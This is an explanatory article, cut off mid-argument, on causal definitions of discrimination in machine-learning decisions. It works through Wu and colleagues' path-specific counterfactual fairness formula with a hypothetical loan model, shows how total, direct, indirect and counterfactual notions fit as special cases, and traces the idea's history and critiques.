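# Total, direct, indirect and counterfactual discrimination as special cases of one path-specific definition

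## Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals, with one loan example

Causal definitions of discrimination are mathematical tests of whether a protected attribute, such as race or sex, affects a decision about a person, such as whether to offer them a loan, a job or a university place. Machine learning researchers developed them for decisions that software makes or helps to make. Simpler tests only compare rates. If a bank approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of black applicants, they show a gap of 20 percentage points. Researchers use causal definitions to examine how the gap arose. The bank may have considered race itself, or something that race had already influenced, such as an address or a salary. Race and the decision may also merely share a cause.

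Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed several such definitions, including total effect, direct and indirect discrimination, counterfactual fairness and counterfactual error rates. In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) then proposed a single formula, "path-specific counterfactual fairness" (PC fairness), and argued that it covers most of the earlier definitions as special cases. A particular definition is obtained by choosing which causal paths to include from the protected attribute to the decision, and which facts about people to take as known. Stating the formula exactly requires causal models, interventions, counterfactuals and nested counterfactuals.

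### Structural causal models and their graphs

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable's value as a function of its direct causes (its "parents") and unobserved background factors. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background factors, which are the only source of randomness. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares such a model to a computer program that starts from random numbers, runs the assignments in order, and outputs one simulated person.

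*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) models graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. In the model, a woman applies to a science department with probability 0.5 and a man with probability 0.5 + λ. The university admits an applicant with probability 0.1, plus α if the applicant is a man, plus β if the department is a science department. The admission rate is therefore α + λβ higher for men than for women. The real gap was 14 percentage points, but the gap alone is not enough to tell whether the university preferred men. If α = 0, β = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the university ignores sex and the whole 14-point gap comes from where people apply. If α = 0.14 and λ = 0, the gap is the same size, but it comes entirely from the university preferring men.

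The causal graph of a model has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It shows which variables enter each equation, but not the equation's form. An arrow therefore allows a direct influence that may turn out to be zero, as α may be at Berkeley. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence.

A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, here from the protected attribute S to the decision Ŷ. A variable in the middle of the chain is called a mediator. S influences the mediator, and the mediator influences the decision. In the Berkeley admissions example, the mediator is department choice.

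Sometimes two variables share a cause that is missing from the data. Family wealth, for instance, might affect both where people live and what they earn. In the equations, a hidden common cause makes the two variables' background factors dependent on each other. On the graph, a dashed double-headed arrow joins the two variables. Wu and colleagues allow such arrows anywhere in the graph, which makes their framework general but some of its quantities hard to determine exactly.

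### The loan example

One small model will serve for every definition that follows. Its graph comes from Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), who in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* drew four variables: race, zip code, income and loan. Race has an arrow to each of the other three, and zip code and income each have an arrow to the loan. That makes three causal paths:

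- race → loan
- race → zip code → loan
- race → income → loan

Zhang and colleagues treat zip code as a redlining attribute, meaning a mediator whose use in the decision cannot be justified. (Redlining is the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. Because neighbourhoods differ in their racial makeup, an apparently neutral address can act as a proxy for race.) They treat income as justified, since a lender can reasonably turn down an applicant who earns too little. Someone has to judge which label fits each attribute, because the graph does not determine it, and a different judgement would change which paths count as discrimination.

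The example below uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. It adds one variable to the original graph, which is whether the applicant would repay the loan. Every variable is either 0 or 1.

| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Probability of the value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S | belongs to the advantaged group | 0.5 |
| Z | good zip code | 0.3 + 0.4S |
| M | high income | 0.4 + 0.2S |
| Ŷ | the lender approves | 0.1 + 0.1S + 0.2Z + 0.3M + 0.2SZ |
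| Y | the applicant repays | 0.5 + 0.4M |

All background factors are independent, so the example has no hidden common causes.

The product 0.2SZ in the table means that a good zip code adds 0.2 to the chance of approval when S = 0 but 0.4 when S = 1. Without that product, several distinct definitions would give the same number. In the table, repayment depends only on income. Once the lender knows an applicant's income, the zip code adds no information about whether the applicant will repay, but the lender still rewards a good zip code.

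Probabilities like these are enough for questions about the whole population. Questions about particular people need actual equations, and for those the example uses threshold equations, the device that Plečko and Bareinboim use for Berkeley. Each applicant draws a random number U_Z, uniform between 0 and 1, and

Z = 1 when U_Z < 0.3 + 0.4S.

Likewise, M = 1 when a second uniform number, U_M, falls below 0.4 + 0.2S. Approval and repayment work the same way, each with its own number and threshold. We can think of U_Z as everything apart from race that affects where a person lives.

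Other equations fit the same data. For example, we can keep the rule for S = 0 but, when S = 1, set Z = 1 whenever U_Z is at least 0.3. The share of good zip codes is still 0.3 for S = 0 and 0.7 for S = 1, but the two models can give different results for the same individual.

### Interventions

The intervention do(S = s) replaces the equation for S with the constant s and leaves every other equation and the background factors unchanged. In the altered model, the decision is Ŷ_s, and P(ŷ_s) is the probability that this decision takes a particular value ŷ, such as approval.

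P(ŷ_s) describes the whole population as it would be if everyone had S = s. It is easy to confuse with the conditional probability P(ŷ | s), which describes only the people who actually have S = s, with whatever else tends to be true of them.

How far apart can they be? Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, work through an imaginary system that decides which teachers to fire. The attribute under suspicion is whether a teacher's class started the year at a low level (S = 0) or a high level (S = 1). The neighbourhood of the school influences both the class and the firing decision: 80% of classes in rich neighbourhoods start high, and 80% in poor neighbourhoods start low. There are equally many schools of each kind. The firing rates are:

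| | Low-level class | High-level class |
|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhood | 1% | 2% |
| Rich neighbourhood | 25% | 6.75% |

The system fires 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 25% = 5.8% of teachers who have low-level classes. It also fires 5.8% of those with high-level classes, so comparing the two rates reveals no problem. But if every teacher had a low-level class, half of them would be in rich neighbourhoods, and the system would fire 13%. If every teacher had a high-level class, it would fire about 4.4%. The problem is the 25% firing rate for teachers with low-level classes in rich neighbourhoods, which is obscured in the observed rates because few teachers are in that group.

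In the loan example the two probabilities are equal, because nothing in the graph influences S and S shares no hidden cause with any other variable. Zhang and colleagues assume in general that the protected attribute has no parents, because they consider it an inherent part of a person. This is convenient and often reasonable, but it is still an assumption about the dataset. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for a tool that predicts reoffending in Broward County, Florida, has double-headed arrows between race and age and between race and gender.

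Here is one intervention by hand: the probability of approval under do(S = 0). The recipe is to take the probability of each remaining variable given its parents, insert S = 0 wherever S appears, multiply, and add up over all the combinations of zip code and income. (Repayment drops out, because the decision does not depend on it.)

| Z | M | Probability of this combination | Probability of approval | Product |
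|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.072 |

The products sum to 0.28, so the lender would approve 28% of applicants if everyone belonged to the disadvantaged group and everything else worked as before.

### Counterfactuals

An interventional question is about a population, with no further information about its members. A rejected applicant usually wants to know whether, given who they are and what happened, the decision would have been different if their race had been different. This is a narrower, counterfactual question, and we can answer it with a structural causal model in three steps.

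1. **Abduction.** Infer the background factors from the facts, by conditioning their distribution on what actually happened.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for S with the new value.
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model with the inferred background factors and read off the decision.

The easiest case is when the facts completely determine the background factor. In an example from *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026), a person's income is 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N encodes nationality as 0 or 1 and U is a personal background factor. Bob has N = 1 and an income of 0.9, so his U must be 0.2. Setting N to 0 and keeping his U at 0.2 gives an income of 0.7. A different equation or graph would give Bob a different counterfactual income.

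More often the facts only narrow down the possibilities. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a driver chooses between two routes, 0 and 1. On half of all days traffic is bad on both. On the other days a route is clear unless it has an accident, which happens with probability 1/2 on each route independently. One morning the driver takes route 1, gets stuck, and wonders whether route 0 would have been clear.

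An intervention gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the chance of a good day times the chance of no accident on route 0. But this ignores the traffic jam on route 1, which is evidence that route 0 was bad too. Before the driver set out, there were four equally likely combinations of good or bad day and accident or no accident on route 1. The jam rules out a good day with no accident. Only one of the remaining three combinations has a good day, so the chance of a good day falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the answer is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

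The loan model behaves in the same way. The threshold for S = 0 is 0.3, so if an applicant with S = 0 has a poor zip code, we can infer only that their U_Z is 0.3 or more. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) therefore lets the abduction step return a set of values. Changing S to 1 raises the threshold to 0.7. If U_Z is between 0.3 and 0.7, the zip code becomes a good one. If U_Z is higher, the zip code stays poor whatever the applicant's race.

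The notation P(ŷ_s | o) means the probability that the decision would have been ŷ under do(S = s), among people for whom the facts o actually hold. The interesting cases are those where the facts contradict the intervention, as when we condition on S = 0 and then set S to 1. For hiring decisions, Makhlouf and colleagues read such an expression as the probability that a white applicant who got the job would still have got it had he been non-white.

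Interventions and plain conditional probabilities are both simpler versions of the same procedure, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains. An intervention omits the abduction step, because there are no facts to learn from, while ordinary conditioning omits the action step.

### Nested counterfactuals

So far, changing S has changed everything downstream of it. To separate the lender's use of race from its use of zip codes, we have to change S along one path while keeping its original value along the other. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causation underlies all of these definitions, showed how to do that in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

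Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. One way to isolate the drug's own effect is to give everyone the same dose of aspirin and compare patients with and without the drug. Pearl instead asks what would happen if each patient took the drug but kept to the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. The two methods can give different answers. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might help that patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug then works if aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, but does nothing if aspirin is held at the patient's drug-free level, which is zero.

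The hiring version is closer to discrimination law. Would an employer have treated a man's application differently if he had been a woman with the same qualifications?

There is a hypothetical inside a hypothetical here, and the symbols show it. With a single mediator Z, a reference value s0 and a changed value s1, the nested counterfactual is

Ŷ_{s1, Z_{s0}}

and one reads it from the inside out. Z_{s0} is the value the mediator would take under do(S = s0). Put that value into the equation for the decision, together with S = s1, and the result is the decision in question. Swapping the two values gives Ŷ_{s0, Z_{s1}}, in which the decision-maker sees the old S and a mediator that has responded to the new one. Pearl needed this swapped form to define indirect effects at all, because holding variables constant can block a path through a mediator but can never block a direct arrow.

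*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lays out the four such combinations for a binary S and one mediator. Two of them use the same value of S throughout and are ordinary counterfactuals. The other two are called "cross-world" because they combine a mediator from one hypothetical world with a value of S from another. No ordinary experiment produces them directly, since one would have to observe the same person both with and without the change. Inside a model they are no harder to compute than the ordinary ones, because each equation that takes S as an input gets its own value of S.

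In the loan model, S is an input to the equations for zip code, income and approval. Ŷ_{1, Z_0, M_0} is the decision when the lender treats the applicant as a member of group 1 but zip code and income stay as they would be in group 0, so the change in S affects the decision only through the direct path. In Ŷ_{0, Z_1, M_0}, the change affects the decision only through the zip code path. In six of the eight possible combinations, the change affects the decision through one or two of the three paths.

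## The unified definition: which paths, and what is known about the person

A nested counterfactual changes S along some paths only, and conditioning on facts narrows a question to particular people. Wu and colleagues do both at once in a single quantity, the path-specific counterfactual effect (PCE):

PCE_π(s1, s0 | o) = P(ŷ_{s1|π, s0|π̄} | o) − P(ŷ_{s0} | o)

The symbols mean the following:

- ŷ is the decision of interest, such as approval.
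- s0 is the reference value of S, and s1 is the value that replaces it.
- π is the set of causal paths along which S changes to s1, and π̄ contains all the other causal paths from S to the decision.
- The subscript "s1|π, s0|π̄" means that S acts as s1 along the paths in π and as s0 along the paths in π̄.
- o is what we know about the people in question, namely the actual values of the variables in the conditioning set O. If O is empty, the PCE describes the whole population. The more variables O contains, the fewer people match.

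The PCE is therefore the difference between two approval rates for the same people. The lender would approve them at the reference rate, P(ŷ_{s0} | o), if S were s0 along every path, and at the changed rate, P(ŷ_{s1|π, s0|π̄} | o), if S were s1 along π and s0 along every other path.

PC fairness requires the PCE to be zero. Wu and colleagues also define τ-PC fairness, which only requires the PCE to lie between −τ and τ. The formula does not determine τ. In their experiments, they set it to 0.1, so a gap of up to 10 percentage points still counts as fair.

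The definition applies to one set of facts o at a time. A lender might satisfy it for applicants with high incomes and violate it for applicants with low incomes. To derive counterfactual fairness from the formula, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) therefore requires a PCE of zero for every possible o. Even then, changing S may change the decision for some applicants. If it would get 5% of the applicants who match o approved and another 5% rejected, the approval rate stays the same and the PCE is zero.

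In PC fairness, O can contain S, the features X and the true outcome Y, but not the decision Ŷ. PC fairness therefore covers questions about "applicants like this one", but not about "applicants like this one whom the lender rejected".

### Changing S along a path

An anonymous reviewer of Wu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2019 paper objected that it never formally defined an intervention on a path, and asked how anyone would evaluate the expression. This complaint about the wording is reasonable, because an intervention replaces the equation for S with a constant, and a path has no equation to replace. The paper's definition refers only to an effect that is "transmitted" along π.

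However, *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) had given an exact definition years earlier, crediting it to Pearl's 2001 paper. The definition selects the arrows in the graph that make up the paths of interest, then modifies the equation of every variable. The modified equation uses the current value of each direct cause that acts through a selected arrow, and for every other direct cause it uses the value that cause would have had under do(S = s0). In the modified model, an ordinary intervention on S can affect the decision only along the selected paths, so the path-specific effect is the total effect in that model.

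In the loan example, each of the three arrows out of race starts exactly one path, so we only need to choose a value of S for each arrow. Choosing 1 for the zip code arrow and 0 for the other two gives the earlier nested counterfactual Ŷ_{0, Z_1, M_0}.

Graphs with more arrows need more care because a mediator can lie on both a path in π and a path in π̄. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) works through such a case for college admissions. Race influences a student's educational opportunities (E), which influence academic preparation (C) and the admissions test score (T). Preparation also influences the score. The admissions committee sees only race and the score.

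Suppose the committee accepts that race affects admission through preparation, but objects to the path race → opportunities → test score → decision, because it may reflect access to test coaching or cultural bias in the test. To change S along that path alone, we calculate:

- E_0 = f_E(s0) and E_1 = f_E(s1)
- C_0 = f_C(E_0)
- T = f_T(E_1, C_0)
- Ŷ = f_Ŷ(s0, T)

Each equation also takes the student's own background factor as an input, and this factor is the same for E_0 and E_1. Opportunities take two values in the same calculation: the equation for preparation uses the value that comes with s0, and the equation for the test score uses the value that comes with s1. The result is the decision for a student with the coaching of one group and the academic preparation of the other. The equations determine this decision even though no real student has had both upbringings.

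*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) describes a general rule for writing such expressions, taken from earlier work by Ilya Shpitser. One starts at the decision and works backwards. Every direct cause that acts through an unselected arrow gets its value under s0. If a direct cause acts through a selected arrow, one applies the same rule to its own causes, and continues until only S is left. Wu and colleagues use the same idea, but explain it in the part of their paper about bounds, well after the definition. They call a mediator like E a "witness variable" and give it two values, w1 for its role on π and w0 for its role on π̄.

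What remains is to bring in the known facts. Let u stand for one complete setting of the background factors. Then the changed rate is

P(ŷ_{s1|π, s0|π̄} | o) = Σ_{u: O(u) = o} [P(u) / P(o)] × 1[Ŷ_{s1|π, s0|π̄}(u) = ŷ]

The condition O(u) = o restricts the sum to settings for which the unaltered model produces the known facts. For each of them, we calculate the decision with the mixed values of S. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if that decision is ŷ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the share of matching people who would get ŷ. (If the background factors are continuous, an integral replaces the sum.) These are the same three steps as before, abduction, action and prediction, except that in the action step S now has different values in different equations.

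To calculate how much disadvantaged applicants with a poor zip code (S = 0 and Z = 0) lose through the influence of race on where they live, we set s0 = 0 and s1 = 1, and include only the path race → zip code → loan in π.

1. These applicants have a poor zip code, so U_Z lies somewhere between 0.3 and 1. We know nothing further about the number behind their income.
2. Along the zip code path, S = 1 raises the threshold for a good zip code to 0.7. Applicants whose U_Z is between 0.3 and 0.7 would now have a good one. They make up 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of the group.
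3. Income follows the equation for S = 0, so 40% of them have a high income.
4. The lender still treats them as members of group 0. The changed rate is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.571 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.334.
5. The reference rate leaves their zip codes poor, which gives 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22.

The PCE is 0.334 − 0.22 = 0.114. The lender would approve about 11 percentage points more of these applicants if the effect of race on where they live, and only that effect, were the same as for the advantaged group. The lender fails the test with τ = 0.1 and passes with τ = 0.15.

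The answer also depends on the structural equations. The alternative equation for zip codes, which fits the same data, gives everyone in this group a good zip code when S = 1. The changed rate is then 0.42 and the PCE is 0.2.

### The role of the reference value

In the calculation above, the known facts included S = 0, which was also the reference value. Setting S to the value it already has changes nothing, so the reference rate was the rate at which the lender actually approves such applicants, and it can be read from the data. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, use this fact to explain counterfactual fairness as a comparison, for a person from the disadvantaged group, between the actual probability of a favourable decision and a hypothetical one.

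If the facts include S = s1 instead, the reference rate is also counterfactual. For example, the lender actually approves 78% of advantaged applicants with a good zip code (S = 1 and Z = 1). With the path and the two values of S unchanged, the reference rate for these applicants is 30.6%. It describes them as they would have been in group 0, where only three in seven would still have a good zip code. The changed rate, 42%, describes them in group 0 with only their good zip codes restored.

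It would be more natural to start from what these applicants have and take the advantage away, with s0 = 1 and s1 = 0. The table compares the three calculations for the zip code path.

| Applicants | S changes | Reference rate | Changed rate | PCE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, poor zip code | from 0 to 1 | 22.0% (observed) | 33.4% | +11.4 |
| Advantaged, good zip code | from 0 to 1 | 30.6% | 42.0% | +11.4 |
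| Advantaged, good zip code | from 1 to 0 | 78.0% (observed) | 55.1% | −22.9 |

For the advantaged applicants, swapping the two values of S reverses the sign of the effect, as expected, but also doubles its size because the lender's rule includes the product 0.2SZ. With 1 as the reference value, the lender treats everyone as a member of group 1, for whom a good zip code counts twice as much.

Whether a lender satisfies PC fairness can therefore depend on the reference value. If a lender rewards good zip codes only for the advantaged group, the effect along the zip code path is zero with 0 as the reference value, so the lender satisfies PC fairness, but it does not with 1 as the reference value. Wu and colleagues allow s0 and s1 to be either of the two values of S, so a careful test uses each value as the reference in turn. If π contains all the causal paths, testing one is enough, because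 swapping the values changes only the sign of the effect.

When the facts do not include S, the matching people come from both groups, so the reference rate mixes factual outcomes for those whose S is s0 with counterfactual outcomes for the rest. Nilforoshan and colleagues avoid this mixture in their version of path-specific fairness by using each person's actual group as the reference value and changing S from there along the chosen paths. Their reference rate is therefore always the observed rate among people with the chosen features.

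### The earlier notions as a grid

Choosing π and O turns the formula into a particular notion of discrimination. Wu and colleagues list the notions they recover this way. The list is clearer as a grid, with the known facts as rows and the paths as columns.

| Known facts (O) | Only the direct path S → Ŷ | Paths through redlining attributes | All causal paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination | Total effect |
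| S | Direct discrimination | Indirect discrimination | – |
| The direct causes of the decision, except S | Group direct discrimination | – | – |
| S and all features | Individual direct discrimination | Individual indirect discrimination | Counterfactual fairness |
| S and the true outcome | Counterfactual error rate (direct) | Counterfactual error rate (indirect) | – |

The rows of the table differ in whom the statement is about, and the columns differ in what counts as discrimination. Direct discrimination, for instance, can concern the whole population, a subgroup with the same zip code and income, or a single applicant's complete profile. For a given applicant, counterfactual fairness prohibits any influence of race on the decision, even through income, while individual indirect discrimination concerns only the influence through zip code.

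Direct and indirect discrimination each appear twice because the original sources define them differently. Zhang and colleagues, the source of the loan graph, averaged over the whole population. In Carey and Wu's presentation, the measures Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim published in 2018 condition on the group people actually belong to.

If we know only S = s0 and change S along all paths, we fill one of the empty cells with what statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated. Here it is the average difference that the other value of S would make to members of one group. The loan example has three causal paths, so there are seven ways to choose a non-empty π. With S, zip code, income and repayment as possible facts, there are 16 ways to choose O. That makes 112 combinations, and the grid has names for about a tenth of them. Most of the rest have no name, including the calculation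 for disadvantaged applicants with a poor zip code and the effect of redlining on applicants with high incomes. The formula gives a number for every combination, but someone still has to argue that a particular number measures something unfair.

Carey and Wu give a shorter version of the list. It omits group direct and individual direct discrimination and replaces the two counterfactual error rates with the "counterfactual direct effect" and "counterfactual indirect effect". It keeps the conditioning on both S and the outcome, but their own definitions of these two effects condition on S alone. The grid above therefore follows the 2019 list.

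### Where the definition came from

Path-specific effects started in medicine. Pearl's direct and indirect effects separate the direct arrow from all other paths, and Avin and colleagues wanted finer distinctions. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and the antibiotics may affect survival when combined with AZT. To study the combination, they consider how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics acted on survival as they would have without AZT. This requires switching off one arrow inside the graph, which is not possible with only direct and indirect effects.

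In 2017 several groups applied the idea to discrimination. Zhang and colleagues used it to define direct and indirect discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, proposed that discrimination in general is an effect of a sensitive attribute along certain causal pathways, and trained models under a constraint on that effect. As Chiappa and Gillam describe the method, the constraint keeps the effect within a small range, much like the tolerance τ. A drawback is that the model has to average over every feature that S influences along an unfair path when it makes a decision. In the loan example, it would ignore an applicant's actual zip code, including the part that has nothing to do with race.

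These effects were averages over a population. The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, gave a version for individuals the same year. It takes a person's actual features as known and changes the protected attribute, while holding fixed the features that lie on no unfair path. Chiappa and Gillam then made the individual version their main subject and named it "path-specific counterfactual fairness". They define a decision as fair to a person if changing the protected attribute along the unfair paths would not have changed the decision. Their method for achieving this infers the person's background factors, removes the influence of S along the unfair arrows, recalculates the affected features, and bases the decision on the corrected values, so an applicant who has a good zip code for reasons unrelated to race keeps the benefit of it.

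Wu and colleagues adopted the name a year later and extended the definition from individuals to any subgroup. If the unfair paths are those through redlining attributes, Chiappa and Gillam's definition and the one in the supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* already cover individual indirect discrimination. This makes it hard to accept Wu and colleagues' claim that it "has not been studied yet in the literature", although earlier work did lack a formula that placed the individual case beside the others.

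The effect most similar to the PCE appeared in the same year, in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019). It also combines a set of paths with a condition on who is included, and the paper mentions fairness as an application. The PCE conditions on facts that hold in the real world, before anyone changes S, whereas Malinsky and colleagues condition on the values that the variables have after the change.

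In the loan example, the PCE along the zip code path is 0.114 for disadvantaged applicants who really have a poor zip code, but zero if we instead select people by their zip code after the change. The changed rate then covers only those who would have a poor zip code even if race affected where they live as it does for the advantaged group. The lender would approve 22% of them, the same as the reference rate, because this selection excludes everyone whom the change would have helped. The two approaches agree when S has no influence on the variables in the condition. Wu and colleagues give the example of a person's age in a study of how smoking affects lung cancer.

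The 2019 paper by Wu and colleagues reverses this difference. It states that conditional path-specific effects use the distribution before the intervention and that the PCE uses the distribution after it, but the formulas in both papers show the opposite. Malinsky and colleagues write the conditioning variables with their post-intervention values, while Wu and colleagues keep the background factors that reproduce the facts in the original model. Carey and Wu describe the difference correctly in 2022, and Xintao Wu is an author of both the 2019 and 2022 papers, so the 2019 statement is almost certainly a slip.

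The name has also caused some confusion. "Path-specific counterfactual fairness" can mean either Chiappa and Gillam's requirement for individuals or the general formula. Tang and colleagues note that the short form, "PC Fairness", refers to the formula. The reviewer who objected to the undefined intervention also disliked the short form, because causal researchers already know "PC" as an algorithm that infers causal graphs from data, but Wu and colleagues kept their title.

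The NeurIPS reviewers did not think the unification was difficult. One called the notion of a PCE "quite trivial" and was surprised to find no earlier definition of it. Another wrote that "the main unification is simple" and considered the paper's primary contribution to be its method for bounding a PCE when the data do not determine it. The formula supports their view. Path-specific effects and counterfactual effects both existed already, and adding the condition "| o" to both terms of a path-specific effect gives the PCE. A third reviewer still saw a practical use for the unification, as a framework for identifying new notions of fairness and comparing them with the old ones.

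## Total effect: all paths, whole population

The total effect is the change in the approval rate when S changes from s0 to s1 for the whole population and along every causal path:

TE(s1, s0) = P(ŷ_{s1}) − P(ŷ_{s0})

To get the total effect from the PCE, we leave O empty and put all the causal paths into π. No path then carries the reference value, so the changed rate P(ŷ_{s1|π, s0|π̄}) is P(ŷ_{s1}). Because O is empty, we condition on nothing about the applicants, and "| o" drops out of both terms. The result is identical to the definition of the total causal effect that Wu and colleagues start from.

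In the loan example, the lender would approve 28% of applicants under do(S = 0). Under do(S = 1), 70% of applicants have a good zip code, 60% have a high income, and the probability of approval is 0.2 + 0.4Z + 0.3M. The approval rate is then 0.2 + 0.4(0.7) + 0.3(0.6) = 0.66, and the total effect is 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38.

PC fairness uses the difference between two groups' rates, but some legal tests use the ratio. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes the American "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of the other's counts as evidence that the practice harms that group disproportionately. The loan example does badly on both measures, since 28% is 38 percentage points below 66% and only 42% of it. But a lender that approved 1% of one group and 2% of the other would satisfy PC fairness with a tolerance of τ = 0.1 and fail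 the four-fifths rule.

### When the total effect is just the gap in approval rates

The lender actually approves 28% of disadvantaged and 66% of advantaged applicants, so the plain gap is also 38 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues point out that the total effect and the plain gap always agree if S has no parents, though S must also share no hidden common cause with another variable. The formula for P(ŷ_s) leaves out the probability of S. The formula for P(ŷ | s) includes P(s) but divides by it, so the two give the same result. If S has a parent, the factor for S depends on that parent and no longer cancels.

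In a graph like the one for loans, then, an auditor who calculates the total effect learns nothing beyond the two approval rates.

When religion and hiring have a common cause, the observed disparity and the total effect can differ by the maximum possible amount. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires everyone with a high level of education and nobody else, ignoring religion and address. Education makes people less religious, so strongly that the company hires every non-believer and no believers. The hiring rates of the two groups therefore differ by 100 percentage points. Yet the total effect of religion is zero, because changing an applicant's religion would not change the education that came before it. No causal path from S produces this disparity, so no choice of π can capture it.

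The teacher example by Makhlouf and colleagues is the reverse case. The observed firing rates are equal, but the total effect of a low-level class on firing is 13% − 4.4%, or about 8.6 percentage points.

### The effect on one group

For the effect of treatment on the treated, one of the empty cells in the grid, we put only S into O and all the causal paths into π:

ETT = P(ŷ_{s1} | s0) − P(ŷ | s0)

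The second term is the observed approval rate of group s0, and the first is the rate those same people would have if their S were s1. (The name comes from medicine, where "the treated" are the patients who took the drug. Here they are the members of whichever group we ask about.)

In the loan example, the effect is 0.38 for both groups, the same as the total effect, because the two groups of applicants do not differ in their background factors. In the teacher example, the groups do differ, because the school's neighbourhood influences the level of the class. The table gives the effect of having a low-level class rather than a high-level one, assuming that neighbourhood is the only common cause.

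| Teachers | Firing rate with a high-level class | Firing rate with a low-level class | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.4% | 13.0% | +8.6 |
| Those who have a low-level class | 2.95% | 5.8% (observed) | +2.85 |
| Those who have a high-level class | 5.8% (observed) | 20.2% | +14.4 |

Most teachers with high-level classes work in rich neighbourhoods, where the system fires a quarter of those whose classes start low. These teachers would suffer most from being given a low-level class, but they don't have one. If a teacher with a low-level class complains, 2.85 points is the more relevant figure. The total effect is the average of the two group effects, weighted by group size, so it may not describe either group well.

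### What a zero total effect can hide

Suppose the lender changes its rule, and now approves applicants with probability

0.3 − 0.14S + 0.2Z + 0.3M

It now explicitly marks down members of the advantaged group by 14 percentage points. If everyone had S = 0, the approval rate would be 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.48. If everyone had S = 1, it would be 0.16 + 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.48, so the total effect is zero.

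The total effect is zero because the three paths cancel. Changing S from 0 to 1 has a direct effect of −0.14. It also raises the share of good zip codes by 0.4, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the share of high incomes by 0.2, which adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. (The effects can simply be summed because this rule has no product of S and Z.) Someone might defend the rule as compensation for unequal neighbourhoods and pay, and someone else might call it discrimination against the advantaged group. The total effect supports neither view, since it is also zero for a lender that decides by tossing a coin.

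The effect on individual applicants is not zero either. With the threshold equations, changing S from 0 to 1 gives 40% of people a better zip code and, independently, gives 20% a higher income.

| What improves when S changes from 0 to 1 | Share of applicants | Change in the chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither zip code nor income | 48% | −14 |
| Zip code only | 32% | +6 |
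| Income only | 12% | +16 |
| Both | 8% | +36 |

Nearly half of the applicants would lose from the change and the rest would gain, but the average effect is exactly zero. Regoli and colleagues conclude that we can infer nothing about finer levels from a zero at one level. They add that a non-zero effect proves there is some discrimination, but this is true only if every path is objectionable. For example, a lender that considered only income, and approved applicants with probability 0.1 + 0.3M, would have a total effect of 0.06, even though Zhang and colleagues consider income a legitimate ground for a decision.

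### Can race or sex be a cause at all?

Every calculation so far has set S to a value of our choosing. Some statisticians and social scientists doubt that this means anything when S is race or sex, and if they are right, the trouble affects the whole grid. An early version of the doubt comes from the statistician Paul Holland, who wrote in 1986 that "An attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment". The argument goes roughly like this:

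1. A causal effect is a comparison between what happens to a unit under one treatment and what would happen to the same unit under another.
2. The unit must therefore be able to receive either treatment and still be the same unit.
3. A person could not change race or sex without changing in other ways, and would then no longer be the same unit.
4. So race and sex are not causes, and statements about their effects are really statements about associations.

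Pearl and others reply that a change may have effects even if we cannot carry it out. An intervention replaces an equation in a model, whether or not anyone could make the corresponding change to a person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that there are ways around the practical obstacles. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian puts on white makeup to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann objects to treating race in such experiments as skin colour, a name, or some other sign of group membership. If slavery, immigration law, and segregated housing and schools made the racial categories what they are, those signs are only how we recognise the category. And because the signs also affect how people interpret everything else about a person, two people who differ "only by race" are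 not otherwise identical in the way the comparison requires.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an argument about causal graphs:

1. Each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism, which one can change without disturbing the others. This assumption is known as modularity, and the PCE depends on it whenever it gives different equations different values of S.
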